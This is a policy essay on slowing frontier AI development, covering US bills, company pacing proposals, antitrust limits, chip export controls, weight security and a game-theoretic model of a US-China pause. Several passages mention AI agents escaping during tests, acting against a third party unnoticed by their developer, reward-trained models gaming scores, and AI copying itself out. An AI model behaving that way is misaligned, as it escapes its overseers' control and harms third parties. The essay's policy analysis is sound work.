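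Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. That makes it flexible, but a company might not know what it has to do until the government objects to a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

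If the government can only block models, officials must notice a danger in time, and a company gains by releasing its model before they do. Requiring approval shifts the burden to the company, which has to wait until it can satisfy the regulator, so poor testing may delay its release.

But approval before release comes late, because companies use new models internally for weeks or months before selling them. The known escapes of 2026 happened during tests, and a company could also use an unapproved model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be more likely to notice these dangers.

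Liability makes a developer pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which seems to describe what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Suppose a month's head start is worth $500 million to a developer but adds a 1 percent chance that its model will do $100 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the developer can expect to profit from the head start only if it doesn't have to pay for the damage.

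This stops working when the damage is more than the company can pay. If the developer in the example has only $40 billion, its expected loss is $400 million, and hurrying is profitable again. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies, had only $131 billion on hand. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

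The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, well after the period Amodei was worried about.

### Speed limits from the companies

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

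In November, Amodei listed five principles for a law. Three are safety checks that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two are speed rules. One would set limits meant to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and the other would slow the frontier as a whole. The speed rules depend on the safety checks, because nobody can enforce a limit on research inside a company without seeing what the company is doing. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

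Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Its other voluntary steps include a 14-day wait and a delayed training run, and it hopes to formalize such steps over time. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter to a third of what the same restraint by every lab would. Anthropic's example may be more useful as a trial, because if its evaluators can work without halting research, other companies will find it harder to call the idea impractical.

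On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, suggesting that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal combines a safety check with a speed rule, since no company could pass a limit by skipping the safeguards.

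The companies would need a way to tell when a model reaches a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that typically gives it a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and for years models that predicted text better also tended to be better at most other tasks.

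Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

These objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its agents this way. That would be a riskier way to improve them, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

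Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people predicted text worse than even the small, harmless models of the time. A company would have to work out separately which perplexity scores correspond to dangerous abilities, and the answer could change with each new training method. An index of many tests, some of them secret, would be harder to game than perplexity.

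Measuring computing power isn't a simple substitute. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. President Biden's 2023 order used that number as its main reporting threshold, which would have missed them.

### Speed limits from the government

Researchers at the AI Futures Project think the US government could start pacing American companies with little preparation. They offer four options, from the easiest to the hardest to carry out:

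- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their best models, including ones they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else.
- **Older models for AI research.** A company could automate its research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
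- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

The minimum shares resemble the 5 percent common limit in Gan's model, which lowered the risk from 75 to 40 percent even without extra safety spending. Gan took several of the model's main numbers from the AI Futures Project, so this result isn't independent support.

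A company could cheat by calling its capability research "safety research". The AI Futures Project would discourage this by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that mislabeled a valuable discovery would be giving it to its rivals. Auditors would then mostly check where the chips were working and whether the company had published the results, which is easier than judging the purpose of every experiment.

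The rule on older models would target recursive self-improvement directly. Under it, Anthropic in December 2026 could probably still automate research with Mythos Preview, which its staff had by February, but not with Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Its researchers would work more slowly, but its customers could still use the newest model. But auditors would have to tell AI research from ordinary programming, and the two often look alike.

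The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk the best option if the government does it well. A company could advance as fast as it liked if it could show that this was safe, and it would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But nobody knows how to measure these risks precisely. The proposal's example is a maximum existential risk of 1 percent per month, which adds up to about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). One assessor might estimate a project's risk at just under the monthly limit, and another might estimate it at five times as much. The AI Futures Project concedes that this subjectivity makes the option more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

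| Proposal | How it checks safety | How it reduces the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal teams, auditors and board committees | It doesn't |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations and approval before release | Poor testing may delay approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability and possible limits on capability growth |
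| Amodei's principles | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Speed limits and pacing |
| OpenAI's limits | Proof of safeguards at each limit | No company can pass a limit without the safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | Auditors or risk assessors | A pause, limits on research, or a cap on risk |

### Why the companies can't just agree

American antitrust law may stop the leading AI companies from agreeing on a slower pace, even if they all want one. The law exists to prevent competitors from making deals at the public's expense. Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether the companies had a good reason, and they could see an agreement to delay better models as a limit on output.

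The companies would say that competition makes them careless, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding because, it said, pressure to offer low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that anyone who thought competition was dangerous in a particular industry had to persuade Congress.

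Other forms of cooperation are easier to defend. Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies could test one another's models, share accident reports, pool computing power for safety research, set technical standards and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition. Officials would probably accept a shared test for biological dangers, but a shared release schedule would be much riskier.

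Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even legal cooperation. Felstead warns that the possibility of an antitrust case may keep companies from working together on safety. Companies could consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until the agencies withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring saw possible antitrust problems even in the accord, because its signers promised to meet regularly to set standards.

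The Trump administration may not want to bring such a case. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force, so one of the government's two main antitrust enforcers is already working with the companies on safety. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch urged enforcers to be cautious about intervening in AI. But his reason was that the leading labs keep overtaking one another, which he called "a blessing." A pacing agreement would reduce that competition, so his argument wouldn't help companies that agreed to slow down.

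A sympathetic administration can't fully protect the companies either, because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue under federal antitrust law. A company that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or pass a law limiting the pace of AI development. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A legal limit seems better than a broad exemption, because five or six companies setting the pace in private would be tempted to protect their profits and keep newer rivals behind. A narrow exemption for sharing accident reports and safety tests would carry much less of that risk.

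### What safety checks cost

Opponents of AI rules often say that the rules would set the United States back too far in its race with China. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of such rules in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. That year's main state bills, in California and New York, required the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test their models for catastrophic abilities and report what they found.

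Alexander based his estimate of the cost of such tests on two nonprofits that do them, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He guessed that a company like OpenAI would pay $25 million for similar work. Training its next major model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him the real figure might be 1 percent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He thought later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent.

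His estimate of the training cost now looks too high. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses for training. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. A $25 million testing program would be 18 percent of that, instead of 0.1 percent.

But Alexander should have compared the $25 million with a company's wider spending rather than with a single training run. Companies also pay for failed experiments, research staff and the chips that serve customers, and one testing program can cover several models. His conclusion that the money hardly matters still holds, because $25 million is tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to computing power.

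Delay could matter more. Suppose a company releases a model every 13 weeks and has to finish two weeks of tests before it starts work on the next one. Each cycle then takes 15 weeks, and progress slows by about 13 percent. If the company can train the next model during the tests, every release comes two weeks later but the pace stays the same. A rule that delays only release therefore slows progress much less than one that also stops internal work, but it does less to reduce dangers inside the company.

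The drafting of the June 2026 executive order suggests that companies care a great deal about how long reviews take. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a frontier model before release. Trump put off signing it after the industry and Sacks objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

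Alexander's estimate also covers only safety checks. A rule that limits capability research to 5 percent of computing power is meant to slow companies down, so its supporters can't defend it with his 1 percent figure. They have to argue that the extra time is worth the lost progress and that the rule won't give China the lead.

### Does deregulation buy security?

At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) objects to the idea that a country should give up safety rules for the sake of national security, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a country that moves faster gains a lasting lead, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that the extra speed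 improves security more than the missing rules harm it.

Abiri argues against expecting a lasting lead, pointing out that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Percentages on tests are a poor measure of a lead, but estimates in months also suggest that leads are short. If a lead lasts only four to eight months, extending it by a few weeks does not justify permanently scrapping a safety rule. But a short lead can still be valuable, since a few months were enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to warn the government about weaknesses in encryption.

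Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow innovation comes largely from environmental law. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. He overstates the case when he says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", since both companies also needed better batteries and capable managers. The evidence also may not apply to frontier AI, because carmakers weren't competing for a few months' lead in hacking.

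On security, he expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Rules such as screening orders for synthetic DNA could reduce the biological danger without slowing AI developers. That is one of his best examples because it protects the country even if the dangerous model is Chinese, which American rules for American developers can't do.

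Abiri makes his task easier by attributing to his opponents the extreme view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Some politicians talk that way, but the Trump administration has asked for government tests of frontier models and signed an accord on audits. The practical disagreement is about which rules do enough good to justify their burdens, and Abiri's general case against deregulation doesn't settle whether, for example, the MONITOR Act is better than the accord.

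### Who gains from rules, and who might misuse them

A rule that a large company can easily afford can ruin a small one. Testing that costs $25 million takes up 0.1 percent of a $25 billion budget but a quarter of a $100 million budget. Newer companies might give up or sell themselves to a larger rival, leaving the leaders with less competition. This is the reasonable part of Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture.

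Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. The state bills tried to do this by covering only the largest developers. Alexander worries more about laws that burden everyone who uses AI. Colorado's 2024 AI act, for example, required annual impact assessments from institutions that use AI to make important decisions. A hospital or a small business might respond by not using AI at all, which would slow the adoption that makes a country stronger.

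However, deciding which developers the rules should cover is getting harder. If developers can build frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold based on computing power may miss dangerous models, and a lower threshold would include more small companies. A regulator could instead run a quick, free test of what a model can do and require expensive tests only if the results are worrying.

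Regulators also make mistakes, and officials may abuse their power. A California court has found that officials unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. If the same officials had to approve every new model, a company might be afraid to criticize them. A regulator could also be too cautious, because the public blames it for a disaster it failed to prevent but rarely notices a useful product it delayed.

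Congress can reduce these risks by writing the criteria into law, setting a deadline for each decision and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. It can also prefer rules that leave officials little to decide. An auditor who counts how many chips are doing capability research has less room for favoritism than an official who judges whether a model is "safe enough". But a rule based on a simple count treats careful and careless research alike, so it will sometimes hold back work that would have made AI safer.

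## Can the United States slow down without losing its lead?

A limit on every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to carry on. The United States could probably slow down alone for some months, perhaps a year, without falling behind, because Chinese companies learn from American ones and would slow down too. A longer slowdown would require a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

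### A follower slows down too

When a leader stops advancing, its followers run out of things to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries. The follower advances through its own research and through "diffusion", meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped and the follower did no research of its own, more than a quarter of the gap would remain after a year.

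In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but it has to make most of the final progress on its own.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from the United States. The follower would catch up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplied 41 percent of its early progress, and in six months if diffusion supplied none. All of Gan's figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

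If the House Homeland Security Committee is right that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, the United States can slow down more than most people think without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project makes this argument, reasoning that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill and worse American methods to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

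### Some limits make the world less safe

A leader can also slow down without stopping, and it keeps its lead permanently if it still moves at least as fast as the follower could by itself. In Gan's model, moving that fast takes only about 0.85 percent of the leader's computing power. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The strictest shared rule in Gan's earlier paper cut capability research to 0.06 percent, and a leader that followed it while its rival kept racing would lose its lead after about 14 months.

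Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower's AI can cause a catastrophe too. Gan compared several limits on American developers while the follower races at full speed:

| What the leader does | Global risk | Part from the leader's AI | Part from the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Keeps monthly risk under a cap | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Automates research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
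| Spends 5% on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The cap on risk and the rule on older models would both make the leader safer if it had no rival, but they make the world more dangerous when it has one. They slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable and each month carries the most risk, so the follower catches up and two countries run very dangerous systems at once. Fixed shares of computing power instead spread the delay over the whole period. The AI Futures Project thinks the cap on risk is the best of its options for domestic rules, so this result counts against its plan, at least until China accepts a similar cap.

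These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other country's. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only to 94 percent, from 99 percent in a full-speed race. If the follower also adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the risk after the pause falls to 47 percent. Publishing safety research could therefore reduce the risk substantially without any promise from China.

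### "A gift to China"

Many people reject any slowdown. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's pacing plan threatens both routes. Rules that let inspectors recall a model would exclude open-weight ones. Meanwhile, users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

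Leavy is right that badly written rules could stop American companies from publishing models. But a limit on the most capable models needn't cover weaker ones, which are good enough for most users of open-weight models. Qwen became popular while American companies were racing at full speed, so moving faster at the frontier doesn't seem to win over these users.

His second objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. mtslive points out that the need to coordinate with China rests on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, they would not overtake American companies during a slowdown of a few months.

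Slowing down is risky because nobody knows how heavily Chinese developers depend on American progress, and a government that guessed wrong might find out only after losing the lead. The United States could start with a small slowdown and see whether Chinese models also improve more slowly. Clear results would take months, and the test might miss progress in secret Chinese models, but it would risk much less than a year-long halt.

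### Export controls

The United States could slow down for longer if its lead were longer. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. A 10 percent cut in either adds only about 0.6 months. Chip restrictions mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security at AI companies mainly reduces diffusion.

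Keeping the present advantage in chips may matter more. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if none of the leader's advances spread to it.

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times. Both countries tightened their restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of that year the Trump administration was holding off on new controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. According to CEPA's *US Chips and China*, the administration began considering licenses for some previously restricted AI chips case by case in January 2026, and weeks later it imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips.

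The administration has since reversed course, restricting sales to Chinese companies' operations outside mainland China, which had been a way around the rules. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China* defends the change. The administration also tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

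Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticizes the administration for "auctioning access to the highest bidder" instead of deciding what the controls are for. The criticism seems fair, because a chip sold under a license trains models just as well after the rules tighten.

The export controls seem to slow China down. Chinese chipmakers have suffered from equipment shortages, bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips, according to observers cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). The large American advantage in computing power is weaker evidence, because American companies have spent far more and would have been ahead in chips even without controls.

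Critics say the controls backfire. An opinion article in The Washington Times argues that they gave Beijing a reason to fund a competitor to Nvidia and cost American chipmakers the sales that pay for their research. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators also predict that more curbs will speed up China's self-sufficiency, though they would probably say so whether or not the curbs were working. Huawei is now China's main designer of AI chips, although commentators once called American sanctions on it a "lethal blow".

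Both sides can be right about different periods. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, so for the next few years the controls probably hurt China more than they help it. In ten years, China might have a stronger chip industry because of them. If the purpose is to gain a year or two for safety work, the near term matters more. Loosening the controls might not undo the long-term effect, since China has restricted imports of a chip the United States was willing to sell.

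Better enforcement of chip export rules would cost the United States little. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* reports that documented smuggling profits are far larger than the budget of the bureau that enforces the rules, and it recommends location checks for chips. A trusted server could send a chip a message and time the reply. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors would then look for chips whose replies are late or missing. Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which would need a separate rule.

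### Protecting model weights

A slower race would make stealing a model's weights more tempting, because theft would become the quickest way to get ahead. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). No public case so far involves the weights themselves.

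Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their computers, because the files are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and at one byte each, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about six hours at a gigabit per second. At a megabit per second, copying it would take almost nine months, and somebody would probably notice. This limit suits research computers better than data centers that serve millions of customers, which have to send out much more data. Developers can also reduce the number of employees who have access to the weights.

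Weight security is one of the few policies that help with all three parts of national safety. It keeps hostile states and criminals from stealing models, and some of the same barriers would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out. It doesn't require a developer to skip any tests. But the best foreign hackers might still get through, since RAND considered its highest security standard unachievable for now.

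Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because customers can still see the model's answers. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and warn one another about them, or keep their strongest models from the public. But withholding models also keeps them from defenders, who need them to find and fix flaws. And if companies keep their safety research secret too, they lose the large benefit that Gan found when the follower learns from it.

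### What a joint pause would add

Better security and tighter controls might extend a slowdown by a few months. A joint pause could last much longer. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, barely better than the 29 percent for a pause by the leader alone. But the leader alone can't pause for more than 12 months without being overtaken. After a joint pause of 24 months the risk falls to 7 percent, and after 36 months to 2.3 percent. (If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, the 24-month figure is 79 percent.)

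Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives both countries these payoffs, which are invented but follow from assumptions about survival, power and cost:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The United States and its rival both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Trust therefore isn't enough to secure a pause, and the countries need monitoring. In Katzke and Futerman's example, by contrast, a country would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

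Monitoring works in this model because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own program. The cheater then gets 1.0, the payoff from a race, instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as the payoff from keeping the agreement.

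That standard is surprisingly low, but under it a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. A government that feared a reckless or overconfident rival would want much better odds and would have to pay for them.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

During a pause, the leading country has to detect a rival's cheating and respond before the rival catches up. Gan calls the time it has to do this the response window. When the pause starts, a rival that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, so the window is 12 months.

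During the pause, both countries keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year has four times as many chips as at the start and needs 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it has 16 times as many and needs 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to respond as it had at the start.

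Inspectors must then find cheating faster. At the start, about a 3.2 percent chance of detecting it each month is enough, but after two years the chance has to be 6.7 percent. More intensive monitoring costs more, and in Gan's example neither country will pay for a chance higher than about 5.6 percent, because above that the agreement is worth less to it than a race. The required chance reaches that limit at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can't last.

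| What changes in Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

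Month 18.9 is a poor basis for planning a treaty because it depends on invented risks in the model's payoffs. When Gan replaced them with the much higher risks from the rest of the model, cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart if the other side cheats isn't believable. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the leader to carry out that threat.

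The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. If chips keep accumulating, an agreement that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third, even if everyone complies. Negotiators could tighten inspections over time, limit the growth of computing power, or plan a restart in advance.

Being overtaken temporarily might also matter less than Gan's game assumes. In one run of the model, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the finish first because it has more chips. Whether the follower gains from cheating in that case depends on what it can do while ahead. A lead of a few months in hacking could be very useful, as the discovery of weaknesses in encryption suggests.

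### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm that each country uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large undeclared supply. The most detailed scheme for this is in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps:

- Inspectors from both countries watch the few factories that make advanced AI chips, and make sure that new chips go only to licensed customers.
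- They trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC.
- Both countries move their chips to licensed data centers, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

The equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo put its initial cost at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center, a small sum compared with what the companies spend on computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares registering and inspecting factories, buyers and data centers to ordinary food regulation.

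The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This may be optimistic. About a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips, which Nvidia's records can trace only as far as the smuggler. Even 1.5 percent of China's total then would equal roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. More efficient training methods would also let a secret project do more with the same hardware.

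Inspection can itself threaten security, because a visitor who can confirm what a data center is doing may also learn how its owner trains models or how to attack the building. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country vulnerable. Gan's monitoring costs include only money and labor, so they could greatly understate the burden on a government. Equipment that reports only how a data center uses its chips, and nothing about the model, would reduce the security risk if both sides trusted the equipment.

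### The long pause in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in about 2035, when AI is as good as the best human experts, before resuming in 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox: buy time, make AI research completely open, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. The last addresses the shrinking response window. If computing power doubled every six months during the five-year pause, each country would have about 1,000 times as much at the end, and a renewed race would be extremely fast. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to destroy the data centers built since the agreement if the agreement breaks down. But a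 country that had just broken the agreement would have even more reason to keep those data centers, and it is hard to see who would make it destroy them.

The second principle conflicts with the policies for lengthening the American lead, because secrecy keeps China behind and open research lets it catch up. Kokotajlo accepts this because he thinks it is dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the best AI. An American president could try to protect the lead first and trade it away later for an agreement, but probably couldn't do both at once.

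Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement, again led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until superintelligence was safe to develop, but people could still use today's AI. The agreement has no set end date, so it would depend even more on inspections staying reliable as chips and methods improve.

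Past agreements have a mixed record. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years. Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

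### What the two governments have agreed so far

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI, and it came with no inspections.

Talks became more regular in 2026. In September, the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

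A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese power grid. A quick call might persuade Beijing that the damage wasn't a deliberate attack. But the Americans would first have to know that their agents had done it and be willing to admit it. They might not know quickly, since OpenAI needed a long search of its records to learn what its own agents had been doing.

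As of mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could make Chinese models safer without slowing American ones.

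After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds stricter than current American policy, which allows some weapons, once switched on, to choose and attack targets with no further human action. But a government could say that the officer who switched on the weapon was involved in the decision.

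None of this slows the race. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China gives up little by taking this position, because it is behind and a common limit would hold back the leader most. Xi might also be sincere, and the United States could find out by making a specific proposal.

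Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Safety* before the September visit that they expected little agreement, and they were mostly right. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a broad slowdown was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. Keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons is a good candidate, because neither country gains if the other fails to do this.

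### Would China accept second place?

If the United States and China both paused AI development at their current levels, the United States would stay ahead. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to stay permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade with China unless it accepts a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

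The threat could work by making a race less attractive. In Gan's example, if trade penalties reduced China's payoff from an open race from 1.0 to 0.7, cooperation would last until about month 23 instead of month 18.9 under the paper's formulas, because China would have more to lose if inspectors caught it.

China would have to believe the threat, though, and its recent experience gives it reasons not to. The United States escalated its trade restrictions in 2025 and then backed down, and it avoided new measures for fear of losing the truce. China can also retaliate, for example by restricting exports of the rare earths that American factories need. If the threat failed, it could make the race more dangerous, because a country under economic attack might decide that it needs its own advanced AI even more.

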